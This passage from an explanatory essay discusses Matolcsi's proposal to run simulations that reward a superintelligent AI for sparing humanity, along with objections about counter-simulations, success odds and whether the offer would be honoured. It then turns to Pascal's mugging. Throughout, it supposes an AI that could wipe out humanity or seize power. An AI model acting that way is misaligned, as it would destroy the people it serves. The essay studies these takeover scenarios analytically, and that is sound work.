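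Matolcsi intends this as an honest offer. He rules out torturing simulated AIs, mainly for moral reasons, but also because a smart AI might refuse to give in to threats. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible can only gain from the simulations. The case is less clear for an AI that cares only about its own survival. Matolcsi would guarantee its survival if it handed power to a successor that shared human values, give it a 50% chance if it merely spared humanity, and at most 25% if it harmed people unnecessarily. An AI that judged its prospects by what happens to a typical copy could regard this as a threat, because switching off most of the uncooperative copies makes survival less typical.

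One commenter replied that after wiping out humanity, the AI could run its own simulations of young AIs and leave them to pursue their goals. It could run enough of them to make its younger self confident that humans were not in charge of the simulation. But simulations with nothing at stake should not affect an AI that weighs stakes. Suppose humanity succeeds in one world out of 100, and in that world runs 1,000 simulations that each give the AI 10 planets. An AI with a policy of sparing humanity gains 10,000 planets in that world and gives up a total of 99 in the others. Adding a billion simulations with nothing at stake would make the human ones much less probable, but would not change either total.

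For the same reason, if the AI maximises expected utility, humanity gains nothing by running a million simulations with a reward of 10 planets each instead of one with a reward of 10 million. The commenter concluded that only humanity's chance of winning and the size of the reward should matter. Matolcsi accepts this in theory but would still run many simulations, in case the AI reasons less carefully and responds to how probable the simulations are.

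The AI researcher Nate Soares objected that humanity's chance of winning might be far too small. If success takes 75 coincidences, each with even odds, it happens in about one world in 4 × 10²², so the winners would have to give up roughly that many planets for each one spared. Matolcsi does not think the chance is so low. He also argues that what matters is how often civilisations broadly like ours succeed, not how likely ours is to succeed from its present position.

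The offer could also go unhonored even if everyone who makes it now is sincere. A commenter argued that nothing people do today could bind their successors, who will already be safe and may have better uses for the planets, just as an adult would ignore a childhood vow to spend a fortune on comic books. Matolcsi answered that a rich adult might well keep a vow to spend one part in 100 million of a fortune that way. The commenter replied that money matters less to people the more they have, whereas future people who wanted to fill the universe with happiness might value every planet equally. Another commenter thought that a young AI could not settle the matter and would put the chance that the offer is honored at one half. In the calculation above, that raises the credence the AI needs from 1/11 to 1/6.

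An AI known to disregard all simulators would be safe from hostile ones, but nobody would have a reason to offer it planets, so humanity would lose whatever protection the scheme provides.

### Hypotheses that nobody planted

A reputation for refusing works by changing what someone else does, so it is useless against a danger that nobody controls, such as an asteroid. A mugger can take advantage of this by presenting himself as a messenger who warns of such a danger, as Balfour shows in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*.

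In Balfour's dialogue, a man in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will wipe out humanity. He says that the brewery that makes the descendant's beer also develops vaccines, but needs another £2 for its electricity bill. If the descendant buys him a pint, the brewery will finish the vaccine in time. The descendant gives the plague a credence of one in a billion and, assuming it is real, gives the rest of the story one in a million.

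The man has already shown him published estimates that ten quadrillion people could live in the future. At Pascal's own credences, buying the pint saves 10⁻¹⁵ × 10¹⁶ = 10 expected lives. Pascal objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out early for some other reason, but this still leaves a tenth of an expected life, so he buys the pint. The man has claimed no special powers and made no threats, so a policy of refusing threats would not have helped Pascal. A policy of ignoring strangers' warnings would make him ignore true ones. He could instead have asked how many people would invent such a story for a free drink.

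Pascal's problem continues after he has bought the drink. Every action has some tiny chance of affecting humanity's survival, including his choice of where to buy groceries. The road to one shop passes a diplomatic building, and he might crash into an envoy who is about to conclude a peace treaty. Pascal replies that the first shop has calming blue packaging, while the other shop's packaging is a fierce orange that might provoke a politician into a rash decision. He suggests treating the two risks as equal, since nobody can work out which is greater.

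The mugger answers that two far-fetched stories need not be equally probable, and that the slightest difference is enough to decide which one Pascal should act on. Hiller and Hasan think that at least some of these risks cancel out, but grant that their argument covers only risks that have an opposing counterpart.

Nobody invented the risk of hitting an envoy in order to influence Pascal, so he cannot lower his credence in it by asking who would benefit from a lie, or remove it by refusing to give in. The hypotheses in de Blanc's proofs are similar, because they are in the agent's prior before anyone speaks to it. Other people can still profit from such hypotheses. For example, the owner of the orange shop could win Pascal's custom by telling him, truthfully, that envoys use the other road.
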